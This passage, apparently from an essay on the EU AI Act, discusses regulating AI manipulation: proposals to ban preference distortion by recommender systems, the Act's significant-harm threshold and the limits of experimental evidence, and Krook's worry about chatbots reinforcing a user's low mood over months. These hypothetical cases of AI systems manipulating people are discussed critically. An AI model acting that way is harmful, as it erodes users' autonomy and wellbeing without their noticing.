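Their most important proposal is to ban the distortion of preferences as well as behaviour. A recommender system might slowly change what someone likes, and her behaviour might change harmfully only much later, when it would be very hard to connect the two. This is close to the weak form of the thesis that manipulation aims at action. But nearly everything people read or watch changes their preferences a little, so regulators would need some way to tell distortion from ordinary learning.

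According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the Act as passed also applies only where a practice causes significant harm or is likely to. They say the Act and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Their own tests use a lower threshold, partly because seriously harming people in an experiment would be unethical. A regulator therefore cannot get direct experimental proof of the kind of case the law covers. The best available evidence will be that a system changes how people divide imaginary money or use a bonus of a pound or two, and someone will have to judge from that how the system would affect a person's savings.

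In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) is concerned about harm that builds up slowly. For example, a chatbot might reinforce a user's low mood over months of conversations, none of which seems significant. He says the Act covers harm that accumulates, but thinks it is unlikely to prevent this kind. He also doubts that requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI will help much, because people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is an AI, and there is some evidence that such labels increase people's trust.

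Such cases are difficult partly because Parliament's wording requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have made. Someone whose mental health has declined over a year of conversations may have suffered serious harm, but the only identifiable decision may be the decision to keep talking.
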